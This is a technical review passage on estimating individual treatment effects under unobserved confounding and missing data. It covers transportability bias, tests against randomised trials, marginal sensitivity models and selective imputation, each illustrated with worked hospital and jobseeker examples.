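A hospital may also want a range of likely outcomes for each patient. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, built such ranges for a target population with a different mix of available inputs. In simulations, when the method ignored runtime confounding, ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time contained it at the wrong rate at every sample size tested. The corrected ranges came close to 90%. But the correction assumes that people with the same available inputs would have the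 same average outcome under a given decision in the source and target populations. That assumption fails if severe illness is more common among target patients than among source patients with the same inputs.

### Why a correct effect can be wrong elsewhere

Even a randomised trial, which has no confounding, can give the wrong estimate for another population. If treatment had been assigned at random in the severity example, the estimated effect of −7.5 points would be correct for the patients in the trial. But severity is an effect modifier, because the treatment lowers the risk by 10 points for severe patients and 5 for mild ones. At a hospital where 90% of patients with the same recorded inputs are severe, the true effect is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−5) = −9.5 points.

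Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effect on a target population*, work out this error for cases where the treatment effect is a linear function of a person's characteristics. If the missing variable is unrelated to the recorded ones, the estimate minus the true effect in the target is:

Bias = −δ · Δ

Here δ is the change in the treatment effect when the missing variable rises by one unit, and Δ is the variable's average in the target minus its average in the trial. If severe is coded as 1 and mild as 0, δ is −5 points and Δ is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The bias is −7.5 − (−9.5) = +2 points.

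If the missing variable is related to recorded ones, adjusting for those can remove some of the error:

Bias = −δ · (Δ − β · Δ_X)

Δ_X is the difference in the averages of the recorded variables, and β is the vector of coefficients from a regression of the missing variable on them, so β · Δ_X is the part of the shift that the recorded variables predict. The formula assumes that the variables are normally distributed, with the same variances and correlations in both populations. Colnet and colleagues derived it for the average effect across a whole population.

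A missing variable biases the estimated treatment effect only if it modifies that effect and, after adjusting for the recorded variables, its average in the target population differs from its average in the study population. In risk prediction, by contrast, a hidden cause of death such as frailty leads to errors whenever it becomes more common. But if frailty raised everyone's risk by the same amount with or without treatment, the estimated treatment effect would stay correct.

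Filling in the missing variable with a linear prediction from the recorded ones is no better than leaving it out. A noisy substitute can help if it contains information that the recorded variables don't. When the missing variable is unrelated to the recorded ones and the noise in the substitute has the same variance as the missing variable, the substitute halves the bias.

Colnet and colleagues tested the theory on a randomised trial of small classes in Tennessee primary schools. Among 4,218 children, small classes raised grades by an average of 12.8 points. The researchers then drew a skewed sample of 563 children, selected by the type of neighbourhood around the school, and tried to recover the full trial's result from it.

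| Estimate | Effect on grades | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full trial | 12.80 | 10.41 to 15.2 |
| Skewed sample, unadjusted | 4.85 | −2.07 to 11.78 |
| Skewed sample, adjusted for all variables | 13.05 | 5.07 to 22.11 |
| Skewed sample, adjusted for all but neighbourhood | 5.87 | −1.47 to 12.82 |

Adjustment worked only when it included neighbourhood. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The researchers also knew which variable mattered because they had used it to select the sample, whereas an analyst with a real trial would have to guess.

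### From wrong estimates to wrong decisions

The harm from a wrong estimate depends on the rule that turns estimates into decisions. An agency might help everyone with a positive estimated benefit, or only the people with the largest ones. Suppose three groups would benefit by 8, 4 and 1 points.

| Group | True benefit | Estimate if confounding hides 5 points in every group | Estimate if it hides 10 points in group A only |
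|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 1 |

If confounding lowers the estimated benefit by 5 points in every group, an agency with room for one group still correctly chooses A, but an agency that helps everyone with a positive estimate wrongly leaves out B and C. If confounding lowers only group A's estimate, both agencies leave out the people who would benefit most.

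Uneven confounding is realistic, because a hidden variable may influence decisions about some people and not others. Demirel and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to biopsy a thyroid lump. A family history of thyroid cancer strongly affects the decision for a young man with otherwise normal results, but matters less for an older woman with past radiation exposure, who would probably have a biopsy anyway. If the records omit family history, the estimated benefit of a biopsy is likely to be more biased for the young man.

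Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Kreuter (2024), in *The Missing Link*, studied how errors in estimated effects change decisions about jobseekers, though they looked at covariate shift rather than hidden confounding. They trained a CATE model on 5,000 people from German employment records at the start of 2016 and tested it on people from the start of 2018. Since nobody knows the true effects for real jobseekers, they simulated the outcomes of a support programme. They also artificially increased the difference between the training and test populations.

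They then tested three rules for choosing whom to help: helping everyone with a positive estimated effect, helping a fixed number of people with the largest estimated effects, and getting the most total benefit from a budget when costs differ between people. For each rule, they compared the people it selected with those it would have selected if the agency had known the true effects.

The shift did the most damage when the agency could help only a small number of people with the largest estimated effects, because this requires correctly identifying who benefits most. Helping everyone with a positive estimate suffered much less, since it requires only the right sign for each person. The model's average error would not have revealed this difference. The study covers only one type of simulated outcome and one shift, so the rules may rank differently elsewhere. Researchers have developed multi-accurate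 CATE estimators to cope with covariate shifts of this kind.

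## How can unobserved confounding be detected or bounded?

Records of past decisions cannot show whether unobserved confounding is present, because a confounded process and an unconfounded one can produce the same records. In the severity example, half the patients received the treatment. Of these, 33% died, compared with 18% of the rest, even though the treatment lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points. The records would look the same if doctors had tossed a coin to decide whom to treat and the treatment had raised the risk of death from 18% to 33%. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, describe how different causal processes can generate identical data yet imply different treatment effects.

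Evidence from outside the records can help, and it does not have to come from a randomised trial.

### Negative controls and instruments

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. For example, a flu vaccine cannot prevent deaths before the flu season starts. If vaccinated people are less likely to die during that period, they must have been healthier already. Finding no difference is weaker evidence against confounding, because a hidden variable may affect the outcome of interest without affecting the control.

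An instrument is something that changes people's chance of treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose an employment office sends letters to randomly chosen jobseekers, encouraging them to take a course. If the letters raise attendance by 20 percentage points and employment by 2 points, the course raised employment by 2 / 0.2 = 10 points among people who attended because of the letter. This assumes that the letter affects employment only through the course and discourages nobody from attending. Jun and Zincenko (2026) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* that credible instruments are hard to find. The result also applies only to people influenced by the instrument, who may not be the group the office wants to know about.

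Both approaches have led to statistical tests for confounding. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, object that these tests do not measure how strong the confounding is, so with enough data the tests would reject a study whose confounding was too weak to matter.

### Comparing the records with a trial

A randomised trial can be used to check for confounding more directly. Trials are usually small and exclude many kinds of patients, so a hospital may still need its records to estimate who benefits. But it can test those estimates against the trial's results for the kinds of patients the trial included.

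The simplest test compares the average effect in the trial with the average effect estimated from the records. It can miss errors that cancel out. If confounding makes a treatment look 10 points better than it is for men and 10 points worse than it is for women, the average over equal numbers of men and women is correct even though the estimate for every individual is wrong.

Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, devised a test that compares the CATE in a trial with the CATE in observational records, for all kinds of people at once. If p is the probability of treatment in the trial, each treated participant gets a score of Y/p and each untreated participant a score of −Y/(1 − p). Among people with the same inputs, these scores average to the treatment effect. The researchers calculate a second set of scores from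 the records. If the records are unconfounded and the effect carries over between the two populations, these scores average to the same effect, so the difference between the two sets should average zero for every kind of person. The test looks for groups of similar people whose differences point in the same direction, and shows where the two sources disagree most.

The test compares treatment effects rather than risks because a hidden variable such as frailty can change the risks without changing the benefit. Hussain's team cite a blood pressure trial in which chronic kidney disease strongly affected patients' risk but did not significantly change the effect of treatment.

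They tried the test on data from the Women's Health Initiative, a study of older women that included both a trial of hormone therapy and an observational study. To add bias of a known strength, they randomly removed some of the women in the observational data who had not taken hormones and had none of the outcomes of interest, such as a stroke or hip fracture. They then resampled the data many times and counted how often each test rejected the observational study.

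| Chance of removing such a woman | Test across all inputs | Comparison of average effects | Comparison in preset subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| 5% | 67% | 58% | 40% |
| 10% | 94% | 88% | 67% |
| 15% | 100% | 98% | 91% |

The new test was the best at detecting the added bias, but only modestly better than the comparison of averages. The 29% in the first row is hard to interpret because the original data may already have been confounded. The test also can't identify which assumption failed. Hussain and colleagues note that it would also reject if a hidden effect modifier were more common in one population than the other.

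### Correcting the records with a small trial

If a trial shows that the records are wrong, it may also show how to correct them. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, split the true effect into two parts:

τ(x) = ω(x) + η(x)

Here τ(x) is the CATE, ω(x) is the difference between treated and untreated people in the records, and η(x) is the correction for confounding. The analyst first estimates ω from the records, then uses the trial to fit η. ω can be a complicated function because the records contain plenty of data, but η has to be a simple one, such as a linear function, because the trial is small.

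Suppose that in the records a treatment appears to raise the risk of death by 15 percentage points at age 40 and 11 points at age 50, while in a trial it lowers the risk by 7.5 and 9.5 points. The corrections needed to match the trial are −22.5 and −20.5 points. If the correction is linear in age, it shrinks by 2 points per decade and reaches −16.5 points at age 70. If the records show an increase of 5 points at that age, the corrected effect is 5 − 16.5 = −11.5 points, even though the trial included nobody over 50.

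Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true CATE as both datasets grow, if the correction has the assumed form and being in the trial does not change people's outcomes. Assuming a form for the correction is weaker than assuming no confounding, which would require the correction to be zero everywhere. But researchers cannot use the trial to confirm that the form holds for people unlike its participants. If doctors stop favouring severe cases once patients pass 65, the correction in the example is wrong for 70-year-olds.

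The researchers tested the method on the Tennessee class-size trial. They treated a random sample of rural and inner-city pupils as a small trial. They built confounded records from the other pupils by keeping only the lower-scoring half of the children in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. They also hid the type of neighbourhood. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than standard estimates from either dataset alone. This was probably an easy test, because removing the top half of scores everywhere biases the estimate by a similar amount for most children, and a linear function can correct that well.

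### The marginal sensitivity model

Without a trial, an analyst can still carry out a sensitivity analysis, which starts from an assumed maximum strength of confounding. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, measures this strength by the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it. Let e(x) be the propensity score and e(x, u) the probability of treatment for someone whose hidden variables are also known. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, write the model as:

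1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

Knowing the hidden variables can multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment by at most Λ (Γ in some papers). If Λ = 1, there is no unobserved confounding. The model does not limit the number of hidden variables or how strongly they affect the outcome.

In the severity example, the propensity score is 0.5, so the odds of treatment are 1. Once severity is known, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 for severe patients and 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 for mild ones. Both differ from 1 by a factor of 4, so the true value of Λ is 4.

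An analyst who knew each patient's severity could remove the confounding by giving every treated patient a weight of 1/e(x, u). A treated patient of a kind that doctors seldom treated would then also stand in for the similar patients who went untreated. Because 1/e(x, u) equals 1 + (1 − e(x, u))/e(x, u), the model puts limits on this weight:

1 + (1/Λ) · (1 − e(x))/e(x) ≤ weight ≤ 1 + Λ · (1 − e(x))/e(x)

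With a propensity score of 0.5 and Λ = 4, every weight lies between 1.25 and 5. The analyst doesn't know each patient's correct weight, so the next step is to find the allowed weights that give the highest and lowest risks.

If doctors treated 100 of 200 patients, the weights of those 100 must add up to 200, because they represent the whole group. The same is true of the 100 untreated patients.

- Highest risk if treated: of the 33 treated patients who died, 20 get a weight of 5. The other 80 treated patients, including 13 who died, get 1.25. The weighted deaths are 20 × 5 + 13 × 1.25 = 116.25 out of 200, or 58.125%.
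- Lowest risk if treated: all 33 who died get 1.25, and 20 survivors get 5. The weighted deaths are 41.25 out of 200, or 20.625%.
- Highest risk if untreated: all 18 untreated patients who died get 5, which gives 90 out of 200, or 45%.
- Lowest risk if untreated: all 18 get 1.25, which gives 22.5 out of 200, or 11.25%.

The effect of treatment therefore lies between 20.625 − 45 = −24.4 points and 58.125 − 11.25 = +46.9 points. The true effect, −7.5 points, is inside this range. Subtracting the bounds this way gives the narrowest correct range because, as Dorn and Guo prove, the worst cases for treated and untreated patients can occur together.

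An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya did not require the weights to add up to 200. It would give a weight of 5 to all 33 treated patients who died and put the highest risk if treated at 66% instead of 58%.

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the same bounds by another route, which makes it easy to see when the treatment stops looking harmful. Nobody observed what would have happened to the untreated patients with treatment. But under the model, the probability of each outcome for them is within a factor of Λ of its probability among treated patients. Their risk with treatment is therefore at least 33%/Λ. By the same reasoning, the treated patients' risk without treatment is at most 18% × Λ. Since each group makes up half the total, the lowest possible effect is:

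½ (33% + 33%/Λ) − ½ (18% + 18% × Λ)

This reaches zero when Λ = 33/18 = 1.83. Odds of 1.83 mean that doctors treat 65% of one kind of patient, and odds of 1/1.83 mean that they treat 35% of another. So a fairly mild preference among doctors would put the apparent harm in doubt, if the hidden variable also predicted deaths very well.

| Assumed maximum Λ | Possible effect on the risk of death (percentage points) |
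|---|---|
| 1 | +15 |
| 1.5 | +5 to +26 |
| 1.83 | 0 to +33 |
| 2 | −2 to +36 |
| 4 | −24 to +47 |
| No limit | −42.5 to +57.5 |

With Λ = 2, the range excludes the true effect of −7.5, so a sensitivity analysis can mislead if the analyst sets Λ too low. With no limit on Λ, the range for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. The analyst therefore can't tell from the records whether a treatment helps without assuming something about the confounding.

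The ranges in the table leave out sampling error, so they would be wider in practice. They are narrower when the recorded inputs predict the outcome well, because a hidden variable then has less left to explain. The calculation also needs an estimate of the propensity score, which may be wrong. The bounds from Dorn and colleagues' method can stay valid, though perhaps too wide, when some of the fitted models are wrong. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) extends these bounds to survival times, assuming that the hidden confounder doesn't influence which patients drop out of follow-up.

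### Using a trial to find a minimum strength

A trial can also put a lower bound on Λ. De Bartolomeis and colleagues raise Λ from 1 until the range calculated from the records is compatible with the trial's result, allowing for sampling error. They compare this minimum with the critical value, the Λ at which the range from the records first includes zero. If the minimum is larger, the confounding is strong enough to overturn the study's conclusion.

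In the severity example, a very large trial would find an effect of −7.5 points. The range first includes this effect at Λ = 2.42, which exceeds the critical value of 1.83, so the method would correctly flag the records. However, 2.42 is still well below the true Λ of 4. This is because the bounds allow for a hidden variable that predicts deaths much better than severity, which only partly determines who dies.

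De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative. Its observational study suggested that hormone therapy protects women against heart disease and stroke, whereas its trial suggested the opposite. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to one confounder, the time since a woman started the therapy. The method should therefore flag the full data but be less likely to flag data restricted to women who had not used hormones before.

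| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Minimum implied by the trial | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke | No earlier hormone use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

A test for any confounding at all flagged all four. The researchers count the last row as a success because experts suspect that other confounders affect the stroke results. But the margins are small. A critical value of 1.017 means that almost any hidden confounding could reverse the finding, so the one study that passed is still weak evidence about hormone therapy.

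Like the test by Hussain's team, this method assumes that people with the same inputs benefit equally in the trial and the records. If they don't, the method wrongly attributes the difference to confounding. It can also miss confounding that cancels out on average. Among people the trial did not cover, the confounding could be of any strength.

### How should an analyst choose Λ?

Most analysts have no trial to compare with, so they must choose Λ themselves. This is the most serious weakness of sensitivity analysis, because a treatment that looks harmful at Λ = 1.5 may have a range of possible effects at Λ = 4 that includes both benefit and harm. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calls specifying plausible strengths of confounding the main difficulty.

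Analysts usually judge how strong unobserved confounding could be by benchmarking. They leave out one recorded variable at a time, measure how much this changes people's estimated odds of treatment, and consider whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter more than the recorded ones.

Dorn and Guo give an example with data on 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. Union members earned about 26% more than similar non-members (0.23 on a logarithmic scale). Economists had objected that skilled workers are more likely both to get union jobs and to earn high wages, and the survey only partly captured skill. The union effect remained statistically significant even when unobserved confounding was allowed to change workers' odds of membership by a factor of up to 2 (Λ = 2). By comparison, leaving out race changed the odds by a factor of at most 1.4, and leaving out whether someone was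 a labourer by at most 1.9. Only leaving out whether someone lived in the South changed anyone's odds by a factor of 2 or more. Dorn and Guo concluded that the finding is fairly robust. Studies that followed the same workers over time, and so controlled for fixed traits such as skill, also found a union effect, although their estimates are generally smaller.

This reasoning works only if the hidden variable resembles the recorded ones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that the true strength of confounding can differ from the benchmark by any amount, even with unlimited data. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) likewise warns that benchmarks do not limit how strong the real confounder could be, unless we make the strong assumption that it is comparable to the recorded variables.

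The assumption that unrecorded variables affect treatment no more than recorded ones is often doubtful in medicine, because doctors may rely most on what they see at the bedside and never write down. Suppose that no recorded variable in the severity example changed the odds of treatment by a factor of more than 1.5. An analyst who therefore set Λ to 1.5 would conclude that the treatment raises the risk of death by between 5 and 26 percentage points, even though it actually lowers that risk.

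Leaving out one variable may also understate the combined effect of several, so *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) averages the confounding from leaving out several at once. Λ also describes only the link between the hidden variable and treatment, whereas a confounder must affect the outcome too. Some methods measure both links. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) benchmarked the variables in one company's records this way and found that few were strongly related to both treatment and outcome. An analyst who looked only at treatment could therefore set the limit higher than necessary.

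### Other ways to measure hidden confounding

Rosenbaum's model is older and compares two people with the same recorded inputs. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes it as limiting the ratio of their odds of treatment to at most Γ. In the severity example, a severe patient's odds are 4 and a mild patient's are 1/4, so Γ is 16 even though Λ is 4. Withstanding Γ = 2 is therefore a weaker test than withstanding Λ = 2. Rosenbaum's model suits studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one.

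Both models limit the most extreme case. Suppose doctors treat half of all patients but 99% of those with a rare condition that nobody recorded. The odds of treatment for these patients are 99, so Λ must be at least 99, however few of them there are. An f-sensitivity model instead limits an average measure of how much the hidden variables differ between treated people and everyone with the same inputs, so a few unusual patients have little influence. However, this average is harder to relate to anything a doctor would recognise.

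Javurek and colleagues built a neural network to make these calculations faster. Existing methods usually need a new calculation for each dataset, each kind of patient and each assumed strength of confounding, so analysts often run a sensitivity analysis only as a final check. The researchers trained the network on simulated datasets whose bounds they had already calculated. Given a new dataset and an assumed strength, it predicts the bounds in a single step, orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. The training procedure works for the marginal, Rosenbaum and f-sensitivity models. But the predicted bounds are approximations, which may be poor for data unlike the simulations, and the user still has to choose the strength.

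Instead of the odds, Jun and Zincenko use the number of hidden types of people (such as workers with different levels of skill), which they consider easier to interpret. The main version of their method assumes that outcomes within each type follow a normal distribution. They reanalysed a well-known dataset on job training, for which a standard regression gave an effect of about 0.07. The data were compatible with two, three or four hidden types. With two types, the effect had to be either 0.28 or 0.56, depending on which type among the trained workers corresponded to which type among the untrained. With three or four, the range was as wide as if nothing were known about the confounder, so the conclusions can depend heavily on the assumed number of types.

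*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (Duarte, 2026) measures the violation of a causal assumption by the share of people it affects. In the jobseeker example, an analyst could calculate the possible effects of the course if up to 5% of people skipped it because of the letter. Analysts can use the same method to relax the assumption that the letter works only through the course, or the assumption of no unobserved confounding. The method also finds the smallest share of violations at which the direction of the effect becomes uncertain. It needs variables with a limited number of values, so analysts must first group continuous ones such as income.

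### From a range of effects to a decision

If the whole range of possible effects on the risk of death is below zero, the treatment lowers that risk under every allowed form of confounding, and the model can recommend it. If the whole range is above zero, the model can advise against it. Side effects or costs move the threshold below zero. For example, a treatment whose side effects are as bad as a 2-point increase in the risk of death is worth giving only if the whole range is below −2. When the treatment is scarce, the model must also rank people, and it can put one group ahead of another with confidence only if their ranges do not overlap.

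In the severity example, a hospital that believed Λ was at most 1.5 would withhold the treatment. At Λ = 4, treating everyone rather than nobody could lower deaths by as much as 24 points or raise them by as much as 47, so the records do not show whether the treatment helps. One cautious rule chooses the action whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Here that is treating nobody, which risks at most 24 points of extra deaths rather than 47, so the rule would withhold a treatment that works. The range contains the true effect, but its midpoint is still +11 points because it is built around the confounded estimate.

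Deferring to doctors does better here than treating nobody, but worse than treating everyone. If doctors continue as before, 25.5% of patients die, compared with 30% if nobody gets the treatment and 22.5% if everyone does. Doctors can see how ill a patient is, which is information the model lacks. But deferring helps only if the hidden variable is useful information. If past decisions reflected habit or prejudice instead, deferring would preserve the same mistakes.

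Adding a million patient records would not narrow the range of −24 to +47 points. The remaining option is to run a trial among the patients for whom the range includes zero. The hospital would need about 540 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 30% to 22.5% at the usual 5% significance level.

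## What do missing data do to estimates of individual treatment effects?

An unobserved confounder is missing from everyone's record, but more often a value is missing for only some people. These gaps can bias an estimated treatment effect even if every confounder is among the recorded variables. *Identification and estimation of the conditional average treatment effect* (Zuo, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a review of 130 observational studies in which 88% had gaps in several variables and only 34% stated any assumption about why the values were missing.

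Analysts usually drop people with incomplete records (complete-case analysis) or fill each gap with an estimate (imputation). Multiple imputation fills the gaps several times with some random variation and averages the results. Whether these methods work depends on why the value is missing and whether it is an input, a treatment or an outcome.

### Did the doctor have the missing value?

Suppose a blood test shows whether a patient's illness is severe or mild, and a hospital tests half of its patients, chosen by chance. As in the severity example, treatment lowers the risk of death from 50% to 40% for severe patients and from 10% to 5% for mild ones. A clinician who has a test result treats 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Without a result, the clinician plays safe and treats only 20% of patients, whatever their severity. The records then show:

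| Test result | Share treated | Risk if treated | Risk if untreated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% | −5 |
| None | 20% | 22.5% | 30% | −7.5 |

All three effects are correct. Severity is missing for the untested patients, but it did not confound the treatment decision because the clinician did not know it either. Among untested patients, half of those treated and half of those untreated are severe.

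Mayer, Sverdrup and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Treatment Effect Estimation with Missing Attributes*, call the assumption behind this comparison "unconfoundedness despite missingness". Among people with the same recorded values and the same values missing, treatment must have been as good as randomly assigned. The values do not have to be missing at random. The hospital could have been more likely to test severe patients, as long as the clinician who decided on treatment knew only the test result, or that there was none.

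Mayer's team studied tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding, in 8,248 French patients with traumatic brain injuries. Of those who got the drug, 46% died, compared with 18% of the rest, largely because doctors gave it to patients who looked worse. Many measurements were missing. Staff cannot take the blood pressure of a patient in cardiac arrest, for example, and they may skip a blood test when a patient needs resuscitation. The researchers argue that because doctors had to decide quickly, a value missing from the database was usually unavailable to them too.

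They estimated the drug's average effect with random forests, which combine many decision trees. An ordinary tree splits patients by whether a value is above a threshold. Their version can also send patients with a missing value to either side of the split, or separate patients who have the value from those who don't. When they combined models of the outcome and of the treatment decision (the doubly robust approach), every 95% interval for the effect included zero. With methods that modelled only the treatment decision, they found that the drug significantly increased deaths, which conflicts with a large randomised trial that found a benefit.

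The assumption fails if the doctor saw a value that nobody wrote down, such as a reading on a monitor. That value is then an unobserved confounder for the patients whose records lack it.

### Why imputing everything can be worse than imputing nothing

In the blood-test example, suppose an analyst fills in each missing result with a random draw from the recorded results, half of which are severe. About half of the untested patients then get a "severe" result, but only about half of the patients given that result are actually severe.

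If the hospital has 1,000 patients, the "severe" group now contains 250 tested patients, of whom the clinician treated 200, and 250 untested ones, of whom the clinician treated 50. The death rates in this group are:

Treated: (200 × 40% + 50 × 22.5%) / 250 = 36.5%

Untreated: (50 × 50% + 200 × 30%) / 250 = 34%

The treatment seems to raise the risk by 2.5 points because the untested patients, who are healthier on average, mostly went untreated and make the untreated group look better. The gaps matter even though chance alone decided whom the hospital tested, because a missing result influenced whether a patient was treated, and imputing the result hides that influence.

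An imputation model that also used the treatment decision would make a different error. Among tested patients, 80% of those treated are severe, so the model would apply the same rate to untested patients who were treated, when the true rate for them is 50%.

Leaving every missing value unfilled can also cause bias, because the treatment sometimes determines what gets measured. *To Impute or not to Impute?* (Berrevoets, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of knee pain. Patients who get painkillers or physiotherapy often have no scan, while patients who have surgery almost always have one first.

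Suppose a hospital randomly assigns patients to have an operation or not, and the risks are the same as before. Staff scan 90% of the patients who will have the operation, regardless of severity. Among the others, they scan 75% of severe patients and no mild ones. Among patients without a scan, half of those who had the operation are severe, and 22.5% die. Only 20% of those who did not have it are severe, and 18% die. The operation therefore seems to raise the risk of death by 4.5 percentage points, even though it helps everyone and the hospital assigned it at random. The bias arises because missingness depends on severity only among patients who don't have the operation, so patients with the same missingness pattern are no longer comparable across treatment groups.

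Berrevoets and colleagues call the combination of both problems mixed confounded missingness. They propose selective imputation, which imputes only the variables whose absence the treatment caused and leaves the gaps that influenced the treatment as they are. They prove that this removes the confounding if the imputed variables are independent of the treatment. If a poor imputation leaves them dependent on the treatment, some bias remains.

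They tested the idea on simulated datasets of 10,000 people and 20 variables, with 30% of the values missing. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated CATEs for three standard methods. The T-learner fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated people and subtracts one model's predictions from the other's. The other two methods also use the propensity score.

| Variables imputed | T-learner | Doubly robust learner | X-learner |
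|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| None | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Only those whose absence the treatment caused | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Only those whose absence influenced treatment | 0.92 | 4.37 | 0.49 |

Selective imputation did best with every method, and imputing only the wrong variables usually did worst. But the researchers built the simulations to follow their own assumptions, and they knew why each value was missing. A hospital would have to work out the reason for each variable, for instance by checking whether staff ordered a test before or after the treatment decision. Some variables will not fit either category, because staff order the same test for different reasons.

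### When nobody recorded the treatment

Treatment records can be incomplete too. *Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects with Missing Treatment Information* (Kuzmanovic, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2023) mentions a study of how mothers' body mass index affects babies' weight. The index, which is the treatment in this study, was missing for about half the mothers.

Kuzmanovic and colleagues assume that whether a treatment is recorded depends only on the inputs. Complete records then give unbiased estimates, but there may be very few of them for some kinds of people. Their example is low-skilled workers who rarely join a training programme and rarely report whether they did. Suppose there are 1,000 low-skilled workers, of whom 10% join and 20% report, and 1,000 high-skilled workers, of whom 50% join and 80% report.

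| | Known to have joined | Known not to have joined | 95% margin of error for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | 20 | 180 | ±23 points |
| High-skilled | 400 | 400 | ±7 points |

(The margins assume that about half of each group finds work.) Two covariate shifts combine here: treated people differ from untreated people, and people with a recorded treatment differ from those without one. The researchers prove a bound on the expected squared error of the estimated CATE that contains both:

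Error ≤ 2 × [E₁ + E₀ + B · D(treated, untreated) + 2vB · D(recorded, unrecorded) − 4σ²]

E₁ and E₀ are the model's errors in predicting outcomes for people known to be treated and people known to be untreated, respectively. D measures how much the inputs of two groups differ, v is the share of people whose treatment status is unrecorded, B is a constant, and σ² reflects the randomness of the outcomes. Unrecorded treatments therefore matter more as v grows.

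Their neural network, MTRNet, is trained to make both distances small. It converts the inputs into a summary that is useful for predicting the outcome but not for predicting who got the treatment or whose treatment is on record. With half the treatments hidden, it had the lowest error on three benchmark datasets. On one dataset with simulated outcomes, its error was 1.00, compared with 1.15 for the best alternative, but this difference was smaller than the variation between runs. It did best on data about job training, where the researchers measured the loss from treating the people the model recommended for treatment. Among people whose treatment was hidden, this loss was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the best alternative.

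DANN made the link between satellite images and their labels less stable, and MTRNet carries a similar risk because it uses the same training technique. The proof assumes that the summary loses no information about the inputs. If the network discards a confounder because it reveals who was treated, the estimate becomes confounded.

### When the outcome affects whether the treatment is on record

*Learning Who to Treat When Treatment is Missing* (Sundberg, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that recording depends only on the inputs and lets it depend on the outcome as well. For example, an employment office might keep better files on people who found work.

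Suppose 500 of 1,000 similar jobseekers took a course. Of those who took it, 100 (20%) found work, compared with 50 (10%) of those who didn't, so the course raised employment by 10 percentage points. The office knows who found work, but it recorded whether people took the course for only 80% of those who found work and 20% of those who didn't.

| | Found work | Did not find work | Share who found work |
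|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as taking the course | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Recorded as not taking it | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| No record | 30 | 680 | 4% |

The complete records suggest an effect of 19 points, nearly twice the true one, and adding more jobseekers would not change this.

The correction first estimates the share of people who took the course within each outcome group. Among people with a record who found work, 80 of 120 took the course, or two-thirds. Among those with a record who did not find work, 80 of 170 did, or 47%. Applying these shares to everyone gives 100 course-takers among the 150 people who found work, and 400 among the 850 who did not. So 100 of 500 course-takers found work, which is the correct 20%. The same steps give 10% for people who did not take the course.

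In general, let λ(X, Y) be the probability that someone with inputs X and outcome Y was treated, estimated from people whose treatment is on record. Then:

CATE(x) = E[Yλ | X = x] / E[λ | X = x] − E[Y(1 − λ) | X = x] / E[1 − λ | X = x]

This requires that treated and untreated people with the same inputs and outcome were equally likely to have their treatment recorded. The assumption fails if the office kept better files on people who took the course. Sundberg and colleagues also build a doubly robust version, which needs a good estimate of the propensity score. It tolerates errors in either λ or the model of which treatments are recorded, but not in both.

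The researchers prove that, with enough data, the new method is more precise than complete-case analysis even when the recording of treatment does not depend on the outcome, because it also uses data from people whose treatment was not recorded. In one simulation, the variance of complete-case analysis was 1.5 to 2 times that of the new method. The advantage may disappear in small samples, where the additional models are hard to fit.

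They also hid some treatment records in data from two randomised experiments, the Tennessee class-size trial and a study of 230,000 Americans that tested whether letters about people's voting history raised turnout. They ranked people by estimated benefit and measured how much better it would be to treat those at the top than to choose at random. When recording depended on the outcome, methods that allowed for this beat random choice even when only 10% to 30% of treatments were recorded. On the voting data, a simpler method that used the formula directly did better than the doubly robust version.

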